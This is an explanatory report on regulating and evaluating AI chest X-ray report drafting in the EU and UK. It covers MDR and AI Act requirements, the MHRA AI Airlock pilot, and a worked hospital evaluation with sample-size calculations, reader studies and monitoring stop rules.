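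The first part is easy to show for most chest X-ray findings, because doctors have long known what they mean. A benchmark gain from preference training counts only as evidence of technical performance, and only if the benchmark tests the output the model is meant to produce. Question answering is a poor substitute for report writing. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Text-Hallu made LLaVA-Med better at answering questions, but its X-ray reports became less complete.

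The MDR's definition of clinical performance includes achieving the purpose the maker claims and thereby benefiting patients, and its safety requirements include weighing risks against that benefit. But the definition of clinical benefit is broad. The benefit must be meaningful and measurable, and it can be an outcome "related to diagnosis" or an improvement in how clinicians manage patients. A maker could therefore rely on more accurate diagnoses without showing that patients recover faster or live longer.

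The ImageChecker's early results might have met that definition, but they did not carry over to routine screening. The MDR's main protection against this is its requirement that makers keep collecting clinical data on the device after it is sold and update their evaluation. A notified body could then ask why detection had not improved in ordinary clinics.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies its strictest ordinary requirements to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by a notified body. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that companies had questioned whether these rules also applied to devices already covered by the MDR. A political agreement on 7 May 2026 confirmed that they do.

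Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the product's life, and resilience to errors and faults. It sets no minimum score. The instructions for use must state the product's accuracy and how the maker measured it, and the product must perform as declared. A model could meet this requirement with an accurately reported sensitivity figure even if radiologists who used its drafts missed as many findings as before.

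Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The maker must also look for biases that could affect health. Radiology reports often omit visible findings, so a company that trains a model on them would have to address those omissions.

A company that builds on another developer's model may know little about the data used to train it. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to tell such companies about the models' capabilities and limits. The FDA's proposed master file, by contrast, would be voluntary. However, the European duty exempts many free, open-source models, which medical models are often built on.

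Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Users must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Gaube and colleagues' experiment suggests that wariness alone may not help much, so an on-screen warning may not be enough. A reader study with deliberate errors in some drafts would be much better evidence that the oversight works.

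### The 2028 date and the dispute over two laws

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in recruitment and education. Annex III also includes emergency patient triage, so some hospital software may face the earlier date.

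Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists a 12-month delay from the original date for devices, 2 August 2027. The EU made this change through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines not being ready. The MDR still applies during the delay, so a drafting model certified in 2027 would still need clinical evidence.

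How the AI Act and the device regulations should fit together is still contested. The AI Act lists medical devices in Section A of its Annex I, so its high-risk requirements apply to them directly, and the notified body checks those requirements alongside the MDR's. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving devices to Section B, as part of a separate bill to revise the device regulations. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only through rules made under device law. The May agreement on the Omnibus left devices in Section A. Moving them would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

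The case for moving devices to Section B is strongest on accuracy and reliability, where the MDR already requires software to perform as intended and a second set of paperwork may add little. It is weaker on training data and automation bias, which the MDR covers in less detail. Protections in those two areas could lapse if lawmakers moved devices before writing equivalent rules.

### Philips's summary tool in the AI Airlock

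Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from EU directives older than the MDR and contain no Rule 11. The benefits of a device must outweigh its foreseeable risks, but a low-risk product can reach the market on its maker's own declaration. (Northern Ireland follows the MDR.)

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the AI Airlock to find where these rules are poorly suited to AI. Companies test products under the regulator's supervision, in workshops, on computers or in hospitals where the output doesn't influence care. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), 40 products applied for the pilot and four completed it between May 2024 and March 2025.

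One was Philips's AutoImpression, then at an early stage of development. A radiologist writes the detailed findings, and the software summarises the most important ones in the "impression", the part of the report that the referring doctor is most likely to read. An evaluator can check this tool more easily than a model that drafts a report from the X-ray, because it works from the radiologist's text and does not interpret the image.

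Philips wanted to test the tool on a wider range of abnormal findings than its real reports contained, so it used a language model to write 4,000 artificial reports based on real ones from an American hospital. A language model then wrote the impressions, and another scored them from 0 to 10 on four criteria. Two radiologists reviewed those scores for 70 impressions.

| Criterion | Radiologists' verdicts that agreed with the judge |
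|---|---|
| Clarity | 117 of 140 (84%) |
| Groundedness (based on the findings) | 109 of 140 (78%) |
| Accuracy | 105 of 140 (75%) |
| Completeness | 91 of 140 (65%) |

Agreement was lowest on completeness, the criterion that covers omissions. The judge tended to give high scores, often 9, and scored impressions higher if they contained recommendations, even inappropriate ones. The radiologists objected to recommendations for surgery, for example, because a radiologist would not usually make them. If a developer used this judge to choose the better answers for preference training, the model could learn to recommend more treatment.

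The MHRA warns that using one language model to judge another's work can be circular, since both may share the same errors. Human review had problems too. When two radiologists compared 20 artificial reports with the originals, their scores showed no significant positive correlation on any question. The report suggests that the sample was too small or that the reviewers needed more training.

UK rules do not say whether artificial data can count as evidence, and the pilot did not settle the question. Artificial reports could help test a tool that summarises text, but they would be of little use for testing a model that reads X-rays, because a written description of a rare disease does not test whether the model can detect it on an X-ray.

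### Wrong answers, missing answers and over-reliance

The Airlock also tested SmartGuideline, which answers doctors' questions using official British guidelines and drug information. Reviewers found no invented or inaccurate content in its 436 answers, but found 23 cases in 436 answers from GPT-4o. Zero in 436 is still compatible with a true error rate of about 1 in 145.

An earlier version was just as free of invented content but failed to answer 35 of 413 questions, compared with 5 of 436 for the later version. The MHRA report rates these failures as low-risk because they gave the doctor no information to act on. That rating is reasonable when the doctor can easily see that the tool hasn't answered, but it would be wrong for a drafted radiology report, where a missing finding looks the same as a normal result.

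A third project, FAMOS, monitored AI at two hospitals. Researchers reviewed 180 reports and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one site, with fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience all contributing. This is evidence that monitoring can reveal automation bias in practice, but it does not show how many patients, if any, received worse care.

The Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies, including software that writes clinical notes, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

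### The national commission's 2026 recommendations

On 10 September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA published 44 recommendations after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Under its main proposal, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates, new models would enter use under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation as evidence accumulated.

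Like the exchange the FDA has raised, this would allow a product to be used on some patients before its makers had finished testing it. The British version has a better safeguard, because it could limit early use to hospitals able to supervise the product. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes partnerships with providers that can show they are ready, along with extra risk controls. Regulators could also require those hospitals to assign X-rays randomly to drafting or normal reporting, which would test whether drafting helps. Otherwise, a product could gain full authorisation after a year without an obvious disaster, even if no one had shown that it was beneficial.

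The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a way for the public to search for safety problems with a device, and fines for makers that break the rules. Its concern about self-declared Class I products is especially relevant to AI. According to HTN, the commission found that many AI products reach the market this way, which leaves regulators with limited knowledge of their risks and benefits. In earlier research for the commission, 61% of respondents called the current requirements for clinical evidence insufficient.

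Contracts would set out what the manufacturer and the hospital must each do, so that frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility after installation. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

*Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, states in its foreword, "We require evidence of the benefits, the safety profile and downstream consequences." This statement sets no legal standard. Later rules will determine whether a drafting model must improve patients' health or only radiologists' accuracy and speed.

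The government accepted all 44 of the AI Commission's recommendations on 6 October. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) promises draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026, a consultation on classification in 2027 and a full timetable by spring 2027. The third phase of the Airlock will test methods for monitoring products after sale. The government has committed only to exploring staged authorisation, so a company with a drafting model cannot yet plan on using that route.

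## A worked evaluation of a claimed improvement

Suppose a hospital writes reports on 60,000 chest X-rays a year. A company offers it a vision-language model and says preference training raised the model's accuracy on 1,000 public benchmark questions from 70% to 74%. The hospital could use the model to sort the worklist, the queue of X-rays waiting for a radiologist, or to draft reports. The hospital, the company and their figures are invented, but figures with a named source are real.

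The tests below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, so that a weak product fails before the hospital has spent much on it or it has affected a patient. The hospital decides before each test which result would end the evaluation.

### Checking the benchmark gain

The hospital asks for three versions of the model: the original, the preference-trained one, and one that had ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same examples. It gets these invented results:

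| | Original | SFT | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the X-ray | 70% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy without the X-ray | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| Response to a swapped X-ray | 30 points | 33 points | 34 points |
| Answers that change with rewording | 12% | 11% | 11% |

SFT produces three of the four points, much as it did in the tests by Kim and colleagues. To judge the remaining point, the hospital looks only at questions on which the two trained versions differ. Suppose preference training gets 70 questions right that SFT gets wrong, and 60 wrong that SFT gets right. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, divides the difference by the square root of the total:

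z = (70 − 60) ÷ √(70 + 60) = 0.88

A z below 1.96 could easily be due to chance. The counts against the original version might be 100 and 60, which give a z of 3.16. The model has therefore improved, but the hospital has no good evidence that preference training caused the improvement.

A hospital buys a model rather than a training method, so this result need not end the evaluation. The evaluation would end if the new version were no better than the original or the company refused to supply the original for comparison.

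The evaluation would end at the text-only baseline if accuracy rose as much without the X-ray as with it, because nothing would then suggest that the model had become better at reading images. It would also end if the model responded more weakly to a swapped X-ray, measured as in the tests by Lotfinia and colleagues.

*Knowing or Guessing?* (2025) reports that LLaVA-Med's recall fell by 40% on a set of reworded medical questions. Users don't type questions into a drafting model, but the wording of the clinical information on the request form varies, so the hospital should pair the same X-ray with both "cough, ?infection" and "productive cough, rule out pneumonia". It might stop if a serious finding appeared in only one of the two drafts in more than 1% of such pairs.

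The hospital should run these checks on its own X-rays too. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested a version of MedGemma with every layer adapted. On X-rays from Boston, it changed its answers less often than any other model, but adaptation lowered its accuracy from 88.3% to 84.3%. On X-rays from Spain, its accuracy fell from 59.0% to 40.0%.

### Grading the errors in drafts

Both versions now draft reports for the same past X-rays, and radiologists grade the drafts without knowing which version wrote them. They can use the scale from *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), in which an error is critical if it may affect the patient's care or requires a call to the treating clinician. Other errors need correcting but would not change care.

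Nine radiologists used this scale to compare drafts by MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, with the original reports on 561 X-ray studies:

| | Original reports | MAIRA-X drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences without an error | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Reports with a critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Reports with an omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Reports with a wrong sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |

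Critical errors were about 50% more common in the drafts than in radiologists' reports, and the largest gap was in omissions, which are the hardest errors for a radiologist to catch. A company that quoted only the first row could still say that its drafts matched radiologists' reports.

Radiologists should assign the grades after reading the finished text. For *RadMatch* (2026), the researchers inserted errors they intended to be clinically significant, but radiologists rated 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. Adding severity levels helps only if two radiologists would choose the same level for the same error. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) proposes five levels, but a single clinician reviewed all the cases.

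A total error count can consist mostly of trivial errors. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five language models 100 orthodontic questions. Depending on the model, 73% to 100% of answers contained something unsupported, usually a citation the researchers could not verify. Only 10% to 16% contained an error that could change treatment, and no two models differed on that measure by more than chance could explain.

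The hospital would stop here if, on its own X-rays, the new version made as many severe errors as the original, even if it made fewer errors in total.

### When fewer severe errors could mean more harm

In the expert review by Kim and colleagues, one kind of preference training made severe errors in captions less common and minor ones more common, as the first two rows of the table show. Whether this would help patients depends on which errors clinicians catch. Suppose they catch 90% of severe errors and 30% of minor ones.

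| Per 100 captions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 82.5 | 50 |
| Minor errors | 7.5 | 30 |
| Severe errors that nobody catches | 8.25 | 5 |
| Minor errors that nobody catches | 5.25 | 21 |

Training removes 3.25 uncaught severe errors and adds 15.75 uncaught minor ones. If an uncaught minor error does w times as much harm as a severe one, the two changes cancel out when:

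w = 3.25 ÷ 15.75 = 0.21

The trained model does more harm than the original above a threshold of about 0.2. That threshold depends heavily on the assumed rates. It would rise to 0.62 if clinicians caught only 70% of severe errors, because clinicians who miss more of these errors gain more from a model that makes fewer of them.

The assumed 90% is plausible but unproven for AI drafts. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* says that experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors with clinical consequences. A weight of one-fifth seems high for errors that, by Kim and colleagues' definition, do not substantially change the clinical meaning. On these figures, the trained model is probably still better. The hospital should choose its weight before it sees the results, and stop if the new version has a higher weighted total.

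### How many X-rays to grade

The company adds that its own reviewers found no severe errors in 3,000 drafts. The rule applied earlier to the Kenyan trial gives the 95% upper limit on the true rate when n drafts contain none:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 drafts, this is about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could therefore still mean 60 severe errors a year at this hospital.

n must include only cases in which the error could have occurred. If the company claims that no draft missed a pneumothorax, but only 30 of the 3,000 patients had one, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the same rule applies to subgroups.

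Suppose the hospital finds severe errors in 2% of the original version's drafts and wants to know whether the new version halves that rate. If it tested each version on different X-rays, the number needed in each group would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.01. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The answer is about 2,300 X-rays per group, or 4,600 in all.

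Running both versions on the same X-rays is more efficient. Let f be the share of cases in which the new version corrects a severe error, and g the share in which it makes one that the original did not:

n = [1.96√(f + g) + 0.84√(f + g − (f − g)²)]² ÷ (f − g)²

All three rows below describe a fall from 2% to 1%.

| Severe errors corrected (f) | New severe errors (g) | X-rays needed |
|---|---|---|
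| 1.0% | 0% | 780 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 1,570 |
| 1.98% | 0.98% | 2,320 |

In the last row, the two versions' errors are unrelated, so pairing saves few drafts, but the hospital still needs half as many X-rays.

At the middle row's rates, the hospital would expect about 24 corrected errors and 8 new ones in 1,570 X-rays. The net improvement of 16 is statistically convincing (z = 2.8), but radiologists should examine each of the 8 new errors. If five of them were missed pneumothoraces, the hospital should stop, because the model would have a dangerous new weakness that the average gain doesn't show.

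Small pilots give poor estimates of f and g. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* describes a study planned using a 30-case pilot. In seven cases only the first model was right, and in four only the second was, a difference of 10 percentage points. The planners assumed a difference of 18 points and calculated that they needed 156 cases. With a 10-point difference and their other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives about 440 cases.

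### Subgroups and the option to defer

A new version can improve overall and still do worse for one group of patients. Suppose the hospital grades another 300 X-rays, all from intensive care, and finds that the new version corrects 3 severe errors and makes 9 new ones. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 15% of the time, so the hospital could not tell whether the new version is worse for these patients. It should grade more intensive-care X-rays before going further, and stop if the pattern persists.

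Sharma and colleagues planned for this by selecting their sample so that half the X-rays showed tubes or lines in the patient's body. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also recommends stress tests on difficult inputs, such as images with severe metal artefacts.

The model should also be able to defer, which means withholding a draft when its confidence is low. Deferral lowers the error rate only if errors are concentrated among the low-confidence drafts, which good calibration does not guarantee. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts have severe errors and the model withholds the 100 with the lowest confidence. If those contain 10 of the errors, the rate among the other 900 falls to 1.1%. If they contain only 2, the rate stays at 2%, and the hospital would refuse any use that relies on the model's confidence.

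The evaluation should compare the two versions at the same deferral rate. Otherwise, the new version could appear safer only because it deferred more of the difficult cases.

### Shadow deployment

Running the model silently on live X-rays can reveal faults that past cases don't, such as images that arrive late or without the earlier scan. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports a lack of clear guidance on such trials, so the hospital has to set its own pass marks.

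For worklist ordering, the hospital can also use this stage to choose the settings. Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester did so with software that detects 124 kinds of finding, as *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes. They compared three lists of findings that would move an X-ray up the queue:

| Findings on the list | Lung cancers flagged | All X-rays flagged |
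|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The team chose the list of 32 findings. It assumed that 1% of patients have a visible cancer. At that rate, going from 18 findings to 32 would flag about 216 more X-rays in every 2,000 to catch one extra cancer. The first column of percentages comes from 1,282 patients whose original reports had already described an abnormality, so it does not measure how often the software flags cancers that radiologists miss.

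### A reader study with planted errors

The hospital next tests whether radiologists correct bad drafts. The radiologists report the same X-rays with and without drafts, several weeks apart, and some drafts contain deliberate errors.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI results and three times with simulated ones. The simulated results were wrong for 12 X-rays, with 8 false alarms and 4 missed findings. A hospital testing drafts should instead make most of the planted errors omissions.

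The frequency of planted errors is a compromise. If only 2% of drafts contained one, a radiologist would have to read 1,000 drafts to encounter 20 errors. If a third did, radiologists would become suspicious and check more carefully than usual. One in ten might be reasonable if correct drafts came first, so that radiologists had time to develop normal trust. The measured catch rate would probably still be somewhat higher than in ordinary practice.

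For signed reports to have no more critical errors than the original 3.0%, radiologists would have to remove at least 35% of those in the MAIRA-X drafts (1 − 3.0 ÷ 4.6) and add none of their own. In the mammography experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying those figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated, so the hospital needs to measure how often its own radiologists correct critical errors in the drafts.

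### A prospective study

If the model passes, radiologists begin using it for some patients. The hospital could randomly choose the days on which drafts are available, so that the same radiologists work both with and without them. Independent reviewers would then grade a sample of signed reports from both kinds of days.

If 3% of current reports contain a severe error, showing a fall to 2% would take about 3,800 graded reports in each group. If the hospital mainly wants to save time, it could instead test whether using drafts raises that rate by less than a chosen margin. A margin of one percentage point would require about 3,600 reports per group, but it would be hard to justify because it could mean 600 more reports with severe errors a year at the hospital.

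Copying a margin from another study can be worse. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* used a margin of five percentage points to compare detection rates, and the human readers' rate was 59.3%. The same margin applied to severe errors could let a rate of 3% rise to almost 8%.

The hospital should also record reading time, partly because very short times can be a warning sign. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to produce a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds with AI drafts, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. Twelve seconds may be enough to confirm an obviously normal film, but it leaves little time to look for anything the draft missed. Faster reading does not always reduce accuracy, though. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites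 a study, whose corresponding author worked for the model's developer, in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and sensitivity rose for several findings.

### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

The hospital keeps checking signed reports after the study. Suppose 2% of them now contain a severe error. Each month, radiologists who have not seen the draft or the signed report reread 500 of the month's 5,000 X-rays. They would expect to find 10 severe errors, and the hospital suspends drafting if they find 17 or more.

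If the true rate doubled to 4%, this rule would have about a 78% chance of suspending drafting in the first month and a 95% chance within two. If the rate had not changed, it would still give a false alarm about one month in 37. A suspension should therefore lead to an investigation and another sample, while radiologists report in the old way. Some events should suspend drafting immediately, such as a report on an image that never arrived or a model update that the company did not announce.

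This monitoring would take up most of the time the drafts save. If drafts saved about 29 seconds per report, as measured at Northwestern, they would save this hospital 40 hours a month. Rereading 500 X-rays at the old speed would take 26 of those hours. The hospital could reread fewer once the results had been stable for a year, but it would then detect a decline more slowly.

Before an update goes live, the hospital repeats the paired comparison between the old and new versions. It also needs a plan for withdrawing the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire models.

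### Worklist ordering and report drafting

A model that only sorts the worklist needs less evidence of safety, because a radiologist still reads every X-ray and writes the report. The main danger is that it fails to flag an urgent patient, who then waits too long. The hospital can limit that delay by setting a maximum wait for every X-ray. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Stage | Stop worklist ordering if | Stop drafting if |
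|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | The model misses more than 5% of visible cancers or flags more than a quarter of X-rays | More than 1.5% of drafts contain a severe error |
| Reader study | Radiologists miss more on X-rays that the model did not flag | Signed reports contain more severe errors with drafts than without |
| Prospective study | Urgent patients do not get scans or treatment sooner | The increase in severe errors could exceed the chosen margin |
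| Monitoring | Urgent X-rays exceed the maximum wait | Reviewers find 17 severe errors in 500 reports |

Reordering the worklist may be safe and still help no one, so safety alone does not justify it. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reordering helps in a randomized trial at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays up the queue. Radiologists could see its marks on all days, so the trial isolated the effect of the ordering.

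| Median time from X-ray, 93,326 X-rays | Without reordering | With reordering |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but the time to a scan or diagnosis did not differ significantly. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to arrange the next steps faster, and they advise against worklist ordering in this setting. It might still help in an emergency department, where a collapsed lung needs treatment within hours.

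Other results from the trial suggest that AI might help more by prompting a second look. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal and the software as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 when both called it abnormal. But second looks take work. The software and the report disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and experts found something that needed action in 4,994 of the 26,505 disagreements they reviewed. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which includes 1,756 that nobody reviewed.)

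### The cost of waiting

If the model would have helped, patients continue to suffer from radiologists' mistakes that it could have prevented while the hospital tests it. The harm from this delay depends on the current error rate, which varies widely with how errors are defined. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* cites disagreement between radiologists on 1% to 3% of X-rays in everyday practice. In a study covered by *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers recorded missed findings in 17.8% of their assessments of radiologists' reports and 18.5% of their assessments of AI reports.

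Suppose this hospital's current rate of severe errors is 3%, and drafts would either lower it to 2% or raise it to 4%. After the tests on past X-rays, the hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that drafts help. It expects to use the model for three years, and a six-month study would show whether the drafts help. The table gives the average result of three plans.

| Plan | Severe errors avoided over three years |
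|---|---|
| Use drafts for every X-ray at once | 720 |
| Use no drafts for six months of further testing, then adopt them only if they help | 1,050 |
| Use drafts on random days for six months, then continue only if they help | 1,110 |

The objection is partly right, because six months without the model would mean 300 avoidable severe errors if it helps. But adopting the model at once risks 1,800 extra errors over three years if it is harmful and nobody notices. Immediate use has the best average result only if the hospital is more than about 92% sure that the model helps, and a four-point benchmark gain cannot justify that much confidence.

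The calculation assumes that the study gives the right answer and that the possible benefit and harm are equally large. At a hospital where X-rays wait for weeks because there are too few radiologists, the benefit could be much larger, which would strengthen the case for starting sooner. However, the hospital would also have fewer people to catch the model's errors. It could start by using the model on randomly chosen days, as soon as the model had passed the checks on past X-rays, a shadow deployment and a small reader study.
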